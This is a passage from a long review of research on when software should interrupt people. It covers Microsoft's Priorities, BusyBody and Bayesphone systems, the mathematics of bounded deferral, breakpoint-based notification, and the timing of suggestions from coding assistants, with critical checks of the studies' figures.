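In another test, one of the paper's authors rated the urgency of 200 messages, received over three days, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's expected criticality. The agreement is impressive, but it comes from one person who had helped design the system. It also doesn't show whether the rates of loss are right. With two classes, expected criticality rises in a straight line with the probability of urgency, so the correlation would be the same at 50 cents per minute or at $5, even though the program's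 alerts would be very different. The test supports using Priorities to sort an inbox, which requires only that urgent messages score higher than others, but not using it to decide whether to interrupt someone, which requires the actual amounts.

### What Microsoft deployed

Microsoft distributed an early version of Priorities to its own staff in 1998. It showed unread mail in order of urgency, could play different sounds for different levels of urgency, and could forward messages to a phone or pager. It alerted users when a message reached a minimum urgency, rather than calculating the net value of each alert. As Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Coordinate*, users set this threshold themselves, with separate settings for ordinary time, meetings and different kinds of activity at the desk. The program could hold an urgent message until a meeting ended and the lower threshold applied again.

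Such thresholds are easy to understand, but they hide part of the calculation. The correct threshold is the cost of the interruption divided by the time until the user would look. If an interruption costs $2.00 and the user would look in 20 minutes, the threshold is 10 cents per minute. In a long meeting, the interruption might cost $6.00 but the user might not look for an hour, so the threshold is still 10 cents per minute. Someone who raises the threshold for meetings because interruptions there are embarrassing may be forgetting that they will also go longer without checking their mail.

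The researchers ran the full calculation in Priorities-Attend, a more advanced version that they used as a testbed. It modeled attention with a hand-built Bayesian network. In 1999 they were still working on ways to assess the costs of interruption. They wrote that their experience suggested the approach could fundamentally change how people work with email. The paper reports no trial of whether people with net-value alerts missed fewer urgent messages or lost less time than people with ordinary alerts.

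The classifier and its thresholds were the part of Priorities that became a product. Microsoft released Outlook Mobile Manager, which sent urgent mail to users' phones, in early 2001 and a second version in 2005. Knies describes a simulator in it that estimated how many messages a day particular settings would send. This was sensible because people can judge whether they want five alerts a day more easily than they can put a value on a minute of delay. Microsoft's web page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* names Priorities as an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox. A newer Outlook feature used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to sort mail into high, normal and low priority, but Microsoft began removing it in October 2026, according to Office Watch's *Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox Is Going Away* (2026).

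Priorities had an experimental successor, the Notification Platform, which handled instant messages, news and stock prices as well as email. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes how it evaluated every available device and form of alert. For each option, it reduced the value of the message to account for lost detail and the chance that the alert would not reach the user, then subtracted the cost of disruption. It chose the option with the highest net value in dollars, or sent nothing if every option had a negative value. The disruption costs were defaults that users could adjust with sliders.

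*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2003) describes software that alerted people supervising army units and teams of robots. Its designers also weighed the value of an alert against the cost of interrupting, but they thought nobody could list all the outcomes and payoffs in such settings accurately enough to calculate with. They warned that exact numbers from an inaccurate model give a false sense of security, so they sorted alerts into a few priority levels instead. They also noticed that an alert can be valuable even when the user already has the information, because people forget things just before they need them. In the Priorities model, by contrast, a message has no further alert value once the user has read it.

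Their objection applies more strongly to some of the figures than to others. A program can wait to see whether it correctly forecast when the user would next look, and it can compare its urgency ratings with what the user reads first. It has no similar way to check the $5.00 cost it assigns to interrupting focused writing. Horvitz's group later built two systems, the Interruption Workbench and BusyBody, to estimate that cost from people's own judgements.

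## Interruption Workbench and BusyBody: measuring what an interruption costs

Horvitz and his colleague Johnson Apacible designed the Interruption Workbench to learn how costly an interruption would be to a particular user at a given time. They describe it in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003).

### Labelling recordings of office work

A camera behind the user's shoulder filmed the screen and part of the office while the Workbench logged typing, mouse movements, switches between programs, calendar appointments, nearby conversation and whether the user was facing the computer. Afterwards, the user watched the video and marked each point at which the cost of an interruption changed between low, medium and high, rather than labelling every few seconds separately.

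The user also stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption at each cost level, such as a phone call at a moment they had labelled high-cost. Horvitz and Apacible write that users are comfortable with this measure, called willingness to pay, which decision analysts had already used in medicine and other fields.

The Workbench divided the recording into two-second cases and learned a Bayesian network from them. Given live evidence *E* from the sensors, the network estimates the probability of each level of interruptibility, *Iᵢ*. The Workbench calculates the expected cost of an interruption of kind *D* as Priorities did, but with these levels in place of states of attention:

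ECI(*D*) = Σ p(*Iᵢ* | *E*) × c(*D*, *Iᵢ*)

where c(*D*, *Iᵢ*) is the user's price for that kind of interruption at that level. With invented prices:

| Level | Probability | Price of a silent alert on screen | Price of a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Medium | 0.3 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| High | 0.2 | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Expected cost | | **$1.15** | **$3.15** |

A message worth $2.00 to the user now justifies the silent alert but not the call. The Notification Platform had used about fifteen states of attention. Three levels are easier to label, and the program only has to work out how much the user would mind an interruption, no longer what they are doing.

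### How well the Workbench predicted

The first subject's five one-hour sessions produced 9,384 two-second cases, with 202 changes of level. Horvitz and Apacible trained the network on a random 85 per cent of the cases and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct level 73 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the subject's most common level. For a second subject, the figures were 64 and 37 per cent.

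The random split makes this test too easy. The first subject's level changed about every 93 seconds on average, so a typical stretch at one level contained around 46 similar neighbouring cases. Nearly every test case was within two seconds of a training case, usually with the same label. The Workbench could also train on the first part of a recording and test on what followed, which would have been closer to real use, but the published figures come from the random split.

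Horvitz and Apacible also removed groups of sensors and retrained the network:

| Evidence | Accuracy, subject 1 | Accuracy, subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar only | 53% | 44% |
| Camera, microphone and calendar | 57% | 58% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Computer activity, camera and microphone | 69% | 63% |
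| Everything | 73% | 64% |

Most of the useful evidence came from the computer itself. Once the network had that evidence, adding the calendar helped as much as adding the camera and microphone together.

The models did not transfer well between people. The first subject's model was right about the second subject only 28 per cent of the time, and the second's was right about the first 32 per cent of the time, both slightly worse than picking one of the three levels at random. A model trained on three people was right 55 and 66 per cent of the time, but its training data included the two people it was tested on, so these results don't show how it would perform for someone new.

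Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a model used to calculate costs, because it counts all errors equally. With the invented prices, a model that mistakes a high-cost moment for a low-cost one underestimates the cost of a phone call by $9.50, compared with $2.50 if it mistakes a medium-cost moment for a low-cost one.

### BusyBody: asking people while they work

Watching hours of video of oneself is tedious, so the group's next system collected its labels during the working day. BusyBody (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) occasionally played the sound of a gently strummed harp and showed a small window with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". The window disappeared if the user ignored it for 60 seconds. BusyBody counted an ignored question as "busy" if the user had been at the computer or in conversation at the time.

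Four Microsoft employees used BusyBody for several weeks. Each person's model was trained on between 470 and 2,365 cases, and the four models were right 87, 70, 85 and 71 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often each person was busy. If someone is busy 70 per cent of the time, a program that always answers "busy" is right 70 per cent of the time.

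One participant set the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. A 0.7 probability of being busy then gives an expected cost of 70 cents, so the expected cost in dollars always equals the probability of being busy. That is enough for a slider that holds back alerts when the user is probably busy but, as with Priorities' urgency scores, not for weighing the cost of an alert against the value of a particular message.

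Participants found BusyBody's questions somewhat annoying. The system used the answers to learn when not to interrupt people, but each question was itself an interruption, so it had to decide whether the answer was worth the disturbance.

### When a question about busyness is worth asking

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, treated deciding whether to ask the user a question as a value-of-information problem. Before asking, the program estimated how much the answer would improve its later predictions and subtracted the cost of asking. The researchers themselves set the cost of mistaking a busy user for a free one at $2, and the reverse at $1. They also set the cost of a question at $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not, so if the user was equally likely to be busy or free, the answer had to be worth more than $1.50.

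A two-week study of 37 Microsoft employees compared four policies for deciding when to ask users whether they were busy, with nine or ten people assigned to each policy. One policy asked at random times, and another asked whenever the estimated probability that the user was busy was between 0.25 and 0.75. The other two calculated the value of the information an answer would provide, and one of these could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the user's situation and bring them back later.

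| Policy | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Value of information | 16.2 | 63% | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Value of information, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The last policy asked less than a quarter as many questions as random probing, with a larger share of them at free moments, and its predictions were no worse. This is better evidence for a decision-theoretic method than there was for LookOut or Priorities, because people used the competing versions in their ordinary work. The difference in annoyance is only just statistically significant, perhaps partly because everyone also received two random questions an hour that the researchers used to test the models.

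The accuracy of all four models is less impressive. People answered "busy" to 73 per cent of the random policy's questions. If they answered "busy" equally often to the test questions, which also came at random, a program that always predicted "busy" would have been more accurate than all four models. At the researchers' own prices, it would also have cost less, at 27 cents per prediction compared with at least 30 cents for a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

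The 73 per cent is surprisingly high, because Kapoor and Horvitz had told participants to click "Busy" only if they wouldn't stop to look at an alert even knowing that it contained urgent information. It seems unlikely that office workers are that busy for most of the day, given that the Microsoft employees in Iqbal and Horvitz's study went to Outlook about once every three minutes. Many participants probably used "busy" in its everyday sense, in which case the model learned to predict a milder state than the one the researchers had defined.

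### Bayesphone: ring, divert or ask

*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) applies the same ideas to phone calls. It describes a mobile phone that could ring, send a caller to voicemail, or ask its user before a meeting whether they planned to attend. A desktop computer worked out the best policy for each meeting in advance because phones were too slow.

Users priced a ringing phone during low-, medium- and high-cost meetings, and at different times of the week when they weren't in a meeting. They also priced the delay when a caller from each group, such as managers or close friends, reached voicemail instead. If *p*(*A*) is the probability that the user attends the meeting, the expected cost of a ringing phone is

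ECI = *p*(*A*) × (expected cost in the meeting) + (1 − *p*(*A*)) × (usual cost at that time)

The phone rings if diverting the caller would cost more than the expected cost of interruption (ECI). Suppose the user has a 0.6 probability of attending a meeting, and a ringing phone costs $5.00 in the meeting and $0.50 outside it. The ECI is then $3.20. The phone would ring for a call from the user's manager, which would cost $4.00 to divert, but not for one from a colleague, which would cost $1.00 to divert.

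| What the phone knows | Who gets through | Expected cost of the two calls |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't asked | Manager | $3.20 + $1.00 = $4.20 |
| User will attend | Nobody | $4.00 + $1.00 = $5.00 |
| User won't attend | Both | $0.50 + $0.50 = $1.00 |

If the phone asks, the expected cost falls to 0.6 × $5.00 + 0.4 × $1.00, or $3.40, so the answer is worth 80 cents. If the user is free before the meeting, asking then costs 50 cents, so the phone should ask. If the probability of attending were 0.95, the answer would be worth only 20 cents, and the phone should not ask.

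Bayesphone can prompt the user when an interruption would cause little disruption, then use the answer when an interruption would be more disruptive. One answer also covers every call during the meeting, so the question is more valuable than it would be for a single call.

In a test on 100 appointments, the models predicted attendance with 92 per cent accuracy and the cost of interruption with 81 per cent. Two members of the team used the phone for four months and said it worked well overall. Setting the prices took them less than 15 minutes, but labelling past appointments took about two hours.

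### What interruptions do to people

The Microsoft systems learned from what users said about interruptions, while other researchers measured the effects in laboratories. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. From this they predicted good moments to interrupt, such as just after someone corrects a spelling mistake, and bad ones, such as halfway through the correction.

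Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. In some trials, a news story filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best ones, according to the results section. (The introduction calls this a 56 per cent *reduction* from worst to best, which would be a much larger difference.) Participants also rated the program 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the predicted best moments.

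The timing of interruptions did not significantly affect how long people spent on the main task or how quickly they returned to it. Adamczyk and Bailey recorded times only to the nearest second, so they may have missed small delays. Some of the bad moments were also extreme, since an interruption during a video clip covered the picture participants were trying to follow.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interruptions could speed people up. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question, either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

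| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The interrupted participants worked about 10 per cent faster and made no more errors. Their emails were slightly shorter, but the difference seems too small to explain all of the time saved. Mark and colleagues think people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose, and become more stressed as a result. The paper does not report that people need 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption, though writers often cite it for that finding.

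The working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the opposite pattern, in which interruptions slowed work but had no effect on stress. The effect probably depends on the task and on whether people can speed up, which participants answering simple emails could do easily.

### Whether willingness to pay measures the harm

If Mark and colleagues are right, an assistant that measured only the time people spent on their own work would treat frequent interruptions as beneficial. Asking people to put a price on interruptions can also capture the stress. However, neither laboratory study asked for prices, and the Microsoft papers don't compare users' prices with any measured harm, so there is no direct test of whether the prices match the harm.

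Research on willingness to pay in general gives some reason to doubt what people say they would pay. In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons between what people said they would pay for something and what they actually paid. The stated amount was on average 3.2 times the real one, ranging from 0.7 to 11.8 times. Kanya and colleagues call the evidence mixed because the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in other ways.

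As with LookOut's threshold, only the ratio matters, so exaggerated prices don't change the decision if users exaggerate them all by the same factor. But in the Priorities example, where an alert was worth $2.16 and cost $2.00, overstating only the cost by 10% would suppress the alert.

The dollar values also depend on how the question is worded. Workbench users stated what they would pay to avoid an interruption, but they could have stated how much they would need to be paid to accept one. Rotteveel et al. cite an analysis in which the second kind of figure was 3.28 times the first on average. At that ratio, the $2.00 interruption would be valued at $6.56. The second question seems fairer if people are entitled to work undisturbed, since they shouldn't have to pay for that right.

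People may also underestimate how much reminders help them. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered 2,306 people a bonus for completing a survey at a later date and asked what they would pay for three reminder emails. For bonuses of $3 or $4, reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points, so each extra dollar of bonus should have made the reminders worth about 29 cents more, but people were willing to pay only 7 cents more. The researchers estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 per cent. Users who undervalue reminders and overstate how much they mind interruptions would set up an assistant to interrupt them too rarely.

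### Privacy

Better estimates of the cost of interruption usually require closer monitoring. BusyBody logged window titles, file names, web addresses, locations and whether the user was speaking. In *How Much is Your Time Worth?*, an article for Microsoft Research, Ross reports that when Horvitz's team hid the calendar from their learning system, it built models that used the camera and microphone instead. Horvitz saw this as a spark of intelligence, but a user who hid their calendar for privacy might object to it.

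The Workbench's results suggest that this monitoring was often unnecessary. Adding the camera and microphone to a model that already had computer activity and the calendar improved accuracy by four percentage points for one subject and one point for the other. For gains this small, most people would reasonably leave both off. In an online study of imagined situations, Talypova (2023) found that many people would welcome software that managed their interruptions, provided they felt in control of it.

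### Newer sensors and language models

Recent systems use the cameras and microphones in headsets and smart glasses. *HeadRoom* (Dissanayake, Sasikumar and Nanayakkara, 2026) estimates whether a wearer's eyes or ears are freer to receive an alert. Small neural networks predict the next moment of video and sound, and the program treats a large prediction error as a sign that the corresponding sense is busy. It needs no labels from the wearer, so it doesn't have to annoy people to collect training data, as BusyBody did.

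In a test of HeadRoom, 25 people watched first-person videos in a headset and pulled a trigger when they noticed a white square or a tone. In demanding scenes, they responded faster when HeadRoom sent the signal to the sense it estimated was less busy than when it sent it to the busier one. This helps in choosing between a visual and an audible alert, but a quick response doesn't show that the alert barely disrupted what the person was doing. The program can run entirely on the headset, so the recordings don't have to leave it. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends that wearers also be able to see which cue changed a system's behaviour and switch that cue off.

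Other signs of availability are easy to misread. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a coding assistant that holds back suggestions when a programmer is typing fast or making many errors. Fast typing is a good reason to wait, but a run of errors may mean the programmer needs help. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) also points out that a steady gaze can show what a child is attending to, but not whether the child is open to an interruption.

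Language models can judge the content of a possible interruption as well as its timing. *MemoProAgent* (2026) searches a year of a user's personal memories for something relevant to what a wearable camera sees, then decides whether it justifies interrupting. On a test that gives credit only if the assistant also stays silent the rest of the time, this raised accuracy from below 10 per cent to about 38 per cent, and to 42 per cent with further training. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) lists balancing expected utility against the cost of interruption as future work.

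A field study of students, *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025), used much simpler clues. Students responded sooner when their phone was unlocked or they were using a messaging app, and were more likely to ignore notifications while using a program like Google Docs. The researchers sent notifications at five minutes to the hour, when classes usually ended and many students checked their phones anyway.

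## Bounded deferral: how long to wait before interrupting

A person who is too busy for an alert now may be free in half a minute. Under bounded deferral, a system holds the alert until the user becomes free or a time limit, called the deferral bound, runs out, and then delivers it. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to choose the bound. Their formula compares an alert now with an alert at a better moment, rather than with no alert at all, as the Priorities formula does.

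### How long people stay busy

Waiting makes sense only if busy people soon become free. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) measured how long 113 Microsoft employees stayed busy, using rules the employees had written to tell a phone-routing system when they were busy. A rule could depend on which program they were using or whether someone was talking in their office. Over three working days, between 10 am and 4 pm, the researchers recorded 4,803 busy periods. These lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

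That is about 14 busy periods per person per day, totalling only ten minutes. But in Kapoor and Horvitz's later study, people answered "busy" to 73 per cent of questions that came at random times. The employees' rules probably caught only a small part of the time they would have called busy, so the 43 seconds may depend more on the rules than on how long people need to finish what they are doing.

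The researchers also matched a week of two colleagues' email with the times when each was busy. If every message had caused an immediate alert, the first person would have received 20 alerts while busy and the second 80. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut these numbers to 4 and 0. For the second person, a limit of just over one minute would have kept all high-urgency alerts out of busy periods. The calculation doesn't show whether either person would have minded the delays. The team then added deferral to Priorities, with a separate limit for each of three levels of urgency and a forecast of how many interruptions to expect.

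Horvitz and colleagues describe the length of a busy period as an upper bound on how long a message has to wait. This is true of each message, but the *average* wait can be longer than the average busy period, because more messages arrive during long periods than short ones. Suppose one busy period lasts 10 seconds and another lasts 190, for an average of 100. A message that arrives at random while the user is busy has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the longer period, where it waits 95 seconds on average. The average wait across both periods is about 90 seconds, while half the average length is only 50. For the 113 employees, the published mean and standard deviation imply an average wait of about 53 seconds.

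### The expected cost of waiting

Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user and *f*(*t*) the loss if the user learns the news after a delay of *t*. Let *g*(*t*) be the probability that the user is still busy at that time. Achlioptas and Horvitz assume that an alert costs a free user nothing. If the deferral bound is *t*, the total expected cost is

W(*t*) = (*c* + *f*(*t*)) × *g*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) × (−*g*′(*s*)) d*s*

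The first term covers the case where the user stays busy until the limit and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the cases where the user becomes free at an earlier time *s* and loses only *f*(*s*). The factor −*g*′(*s*) is the probability density of becoming free at time *s*.

To find the best limit, differentiate W. The two terms containing *f*(*t*) × *g*′(*t*) cancel, which leaves

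W′(*t*) = *f*′(*t*) × *g*(*t*) + *c* × *g*′(*t*)

This is zero when

*f*′(*t*) = *c* × (−*g*′(*t*) / *g*(*t*))

The fraction in brackets is the rate at which users who are still busy become free. Each extra second of waiting slightly reduces the message's value, but it also brings a chance that the user will become free and the system will save *c*. The system should keep waiting while the expected saving is larger than the loss.

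If users become free at a constant rate λ, then *g*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) and the condition reduces to

*f*′(*t*) = λ*c*

### A steady loss

With a mean busy period of 43 seconds, λ is 60/43, or about 1.4 per minute. If interrupting a busy user costs $1, waiting therefore saves about $1.40 per minute. Suppose the loss from delay also grows at a constant rate:

| Loss per minute of delay | Interrupt at once | Wait up to 30 seconds | Wait until free |
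|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.68 | **$0.36** |
| $1.40 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | **$1.00** | $1.58 | $2.15 |

The system should wait until the user is free, however long that takes, if delay costs less than $1.40 per minute, and interrupt at once if it costs more. No time limit, whether 30 seconds or any other, is better than both of these policies, because if waiting is worthwhile for the first second, it is equally worthwhile for every later one.

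Few emails lose value that fast. The message in the Priorities example lost 10.8 cents of value per minute, so holding it for 43 seconds would cost less than 8 cents.

### A deadline

A finite limit on waiting makes sense when the loss from delay rises suddenly. In the earlier example of the moved meeting, where setting off too late costs the user $6, suppose the deadline is two minutes away and delay does no harm until then. If busy users become free at the same constant rate as before, about 94 per cent will do so in time. Waiting until just before the deadline and then interrupting the other 6 per cent has an expected cost of about 6 cents. Interrupting at once costs $1, and waiting until the user is free costs 37 cents, because 6 per cent of users miss the meeting.

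If the deadline were only 30 seconds away, half of the users would still be busy when it arrived. Waiting until the last moment would cost 50 cents, which is better than interrupting at once. The deadline also has to matter enough to justify an interruption. If missing the meeting cost only 50 cents, the system should wait until the user was free.

Many losses rise less abruptly. Achlioptas and Horvitz study S-shaped loss curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. The rate of loss on such a curve can cross λ*c* twice. At the first crossing, further waiting starts to lose more than it saves, so the limit naturally belongs there. By the second crossing, most of the damage has happened, and waiting again saves more than it loses. The system therefore has to compare the total loss from interrupting at the first crossing with the total loss from waiting until the user is free.

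Their published procedure for choosing between these options mistakenly makes the system wait indefinitely whenever the rate of loss crosses λ*c* fewer than twice. A steady loss of $3 per minute never crosses $1.40, so the system would lose $2.15 on average to avoid a $1 interruption. The general analysis earlier in the paper avoids this by including an immediate alert as an option, and a working system should do the same.

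### Users who stay busy

If the rate is constant, someone who has been busy for ten minutes is as likely to become free in the next minute as someone who has just started. The standard deviation of the lengths of busy periods would also equal their mean. In the field data, the standard deviation is about 20 per cent larger than the mean, which suggests that some people, or some kinds of work, have much longer busy periods than others.

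This gives a system another reason to set a limit, even without a deadline. Suppose nine busy users in ten become free after 30 seconds and the tenth stays busy for an hour. A message loses 20 cents per minute, and an interruption still costs $1:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt at once | $1.00 |
| Wait until free | $1.29 |
| Wait 30 seconds, then interrupt anyone still busy | **$0.20** |

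If the user is still busy after half a minute, the system can infer that they are in the middle of something long, so waiting longer for a break is of little use. Achlioptas and Horvitz note that the chance of the user becoming free may change as a busy period goes on, and say they were working on policies to account for this.

### Alerts at breakpoints

The good moments to interrupt in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment were breakpoints, the natural pauses between subtasks within a stretch of work. Psychologists had found that people watching someone fold clothes or wash dishes largely agree on where these pauses occur. Mental effort also tends to drop briefly at these points.

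*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports an experiment in which 50 people did short tasks on a computer, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. They also chose headlines for news stories and decided whether to trade shares. These extra tasks appeared in the middle of a main task for half the participants and between main tasks for the other half. Both groups did the same work, so any differences should come from the timing. The group interrupted in the middle took 3 to 27 per cent longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 per cent more annoyance.

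Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune* *Moments for Interruption*, compared moments that were only a few seconds apart. They had already used the size of people's pupils to measure mental effort during tasks such as sorting email into folders. The predicted best moment in that task was just after the user dropped a message into a folder, and the worst was after they had selected a message but before they dragged it. Twelve people then did similar tasks while an experimenter watched their screens and sent the interruptions:

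| Moment of interruption | Seconds to resume the task | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | – | 1.26 |
| Predicted best | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| Random | 5.66 | 2.35 |
| Predicted worst | 6.69 | 2.07 |

People resumed their work about three times as fast after an interruption at the best moment as after one at the worst. The evidence on annoyance is weaker, because the difference between the best and worst moments was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and interruptions at random moments annoyed people more than those at the supposedly worst ones.

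### Oasis

A notification system has no experimenter watching for moments such as when someone drops an email into a folder, so it has to detect them itself. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that does this from events such as window changes, typing and compiling code. The program distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project to choose some music is a coarse one.

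An application that wants to notify the user tells Oasis which kind of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable delay. If no suitable breakpoint occurs in that time, Oasis delivers the notification anyway. The designers assume that a message is equally useful at any point before the limit, which makes every notification a case of the deadline problem above. Oasis doesn't calculate the limit from the costs of delay and interruption.

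Sixteen students tested Oasis during a two-hour programming or diagram-drawing task. Each received 16 notifications. Some arrived immediately, and Oasis held others until the next breakpoint it detected. Holding notifications reduced frustration by 20 per cent and the time people took to respond by 25 per cent. The average delay was about 90 seconds, which seems acceptable for anything but an urgent message.

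The students also wanted different delays for different content. They preferred to hear about something relevant to their task, such as useful sample code, at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they could still use it. General news could wait until they had left the task. A single cost of interruption can't represent this preference, because whether a pause is suitable depends on the message.

### Coding assistants

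Programming assistants built on language models face the same problem many times an hour. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tested an assistant that waits for a pause in typing before it suggests code. It waits 0.8 to 1.4 seconds when the developer is writing new code and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds when they are debugging. Within those limits, it waits less if the developer has recently accepted many suggestions and longer if they have rejected many.

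Nine developers used three versions in turn, each for at least two weeks:

| Version | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from waiting about a second. The further gain from adapting the delay is small enough that practice could explain it, since everyone used the adaptive version last. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that developers got more help. An assistant that makes no suggestions while people are typing will have fewer rejections even if its suggestions are no more useful.

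Larger suggestions can wait for larger breakpoints. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code during five days of ordinary work. Developers took up 52 per cent of the 155 offers it made just after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. When the assistant offered further help after a developer had rejected one of its edits, they took up only 31 per cent of 39 offers and dismissed 62 per cent.

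Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, which is plausible, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the developer's own work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help of a kind the developer had just turned down. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make the same offer at both moments. The study also counted an offer as taken up if the developer only opened it, and 27 per cent of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

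*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared several timing rules in one assistant. Eighteen computer science students did short programming projects with a version that only answered requests and with two that also acted unprompted. The students engaged with 53 per cent of the 398 unprompted interventions and ignored 35 per cent, while the other 12 per cent disrupted their work. They engaged with about two-thirds of the interventions that came after they ran the program, but ignored around half of those that came after they finished a block of code, often because the assistant had little to add.

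Even with these rules, the students found the unprompted versions more disruptive than the one that waited for requests. On average, they rated the disruption at 1.56 out of 7 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the basic unprompted version, and 3.78 for an unprompted version that also showed where the assistant was working in the file. Good timing makes an interruption less disruptive, but unrequested help still has to be useful.

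### Free users and wrong guesses

In the experiment with the pupil measurements, even well-timed interruptions annoyed people more than no interruption, which suggests that the derivation is wrong to assume that an alert does not bother a free user. A random interruption raised the annoyance score by 1.09 and a well-timed one by 0.43, or about 40 per cent as much. Adamczyk and Bailey's earlier experiment found no significant difference between well-timed interruptions and none, but with only 16 people it could easily have missed a small one.

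If an alert still costs *d* at the moment the system chooses, waiting saves only *c* − *d*, and the condition for the best limit becomes

*f*′(*t*) = λ(*c* − *d*)

Suppose the cost in dollars follows the annoyance scores, so that an alert costs $1 when the user is busy and 40 cents at a good moment. The rate of loss that justifies interrupting at once then falls from $1.40 per minute to about 84 cents.

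The system also has to recognise a good moment. In tests on new users, the breakpoints that Oasis detected matched only about 40 per cent of those the users identified. A simpler version, which didn't try to tell the three sizes apart, found 59 per cent of breakpoints in programming and 52 per cent in diagram drawing. If good moments came every 43 seconds on average and a system missed 41 per cent of them at random, its average wait would rise to 73 seconds. Together with the 40-cent cost of a well-timed alert, this longer wait lowers the threshold for interrupting immediately to about 49 cents per minute. A message that loses $1 per minute should then interrupt the user immediately, although the original model would hold it back.

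Mistaking a busy user for a free one does more harm than failing to notice that a user is free, because it can lead the system to choose a bad moment to interrupt. Pu and colleagues had their assistant offer help after 30 seconds without activity, on the theory that an idle programmer has attention to spare. Participants said that when they stopped typing for that long, they were often thinking hard about a design or a bug. For those users, *d* may be as large as *c*, so the assistant would delay the message without any benefit.

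Programmers may also need far longer to recover from an interruption than the few seconds measured in the laboratory. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, a ten-minute recovery costs $10, and the threshold for interrupting at once rises tenfold. But programmers probably also have longer busy periods, which would lower the threshold again, so the 43-second figure from office workers' rules is a poor guide for this kind of work.

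Bounded deferral also covers only the wait until the user sees the alert. If the alert contains a question, the system may then have to wait for a reply.

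## Electric Elves: handing a decision to a person who may not answer

In June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using software assistants that often had to wait for their users to reply. They called the project Electric Elves and each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If a user was running late for a meeting, their Friday could postpone it and notify the other attendees through their Fridays. It could also order lunch or volunteer its user to give a research talk.

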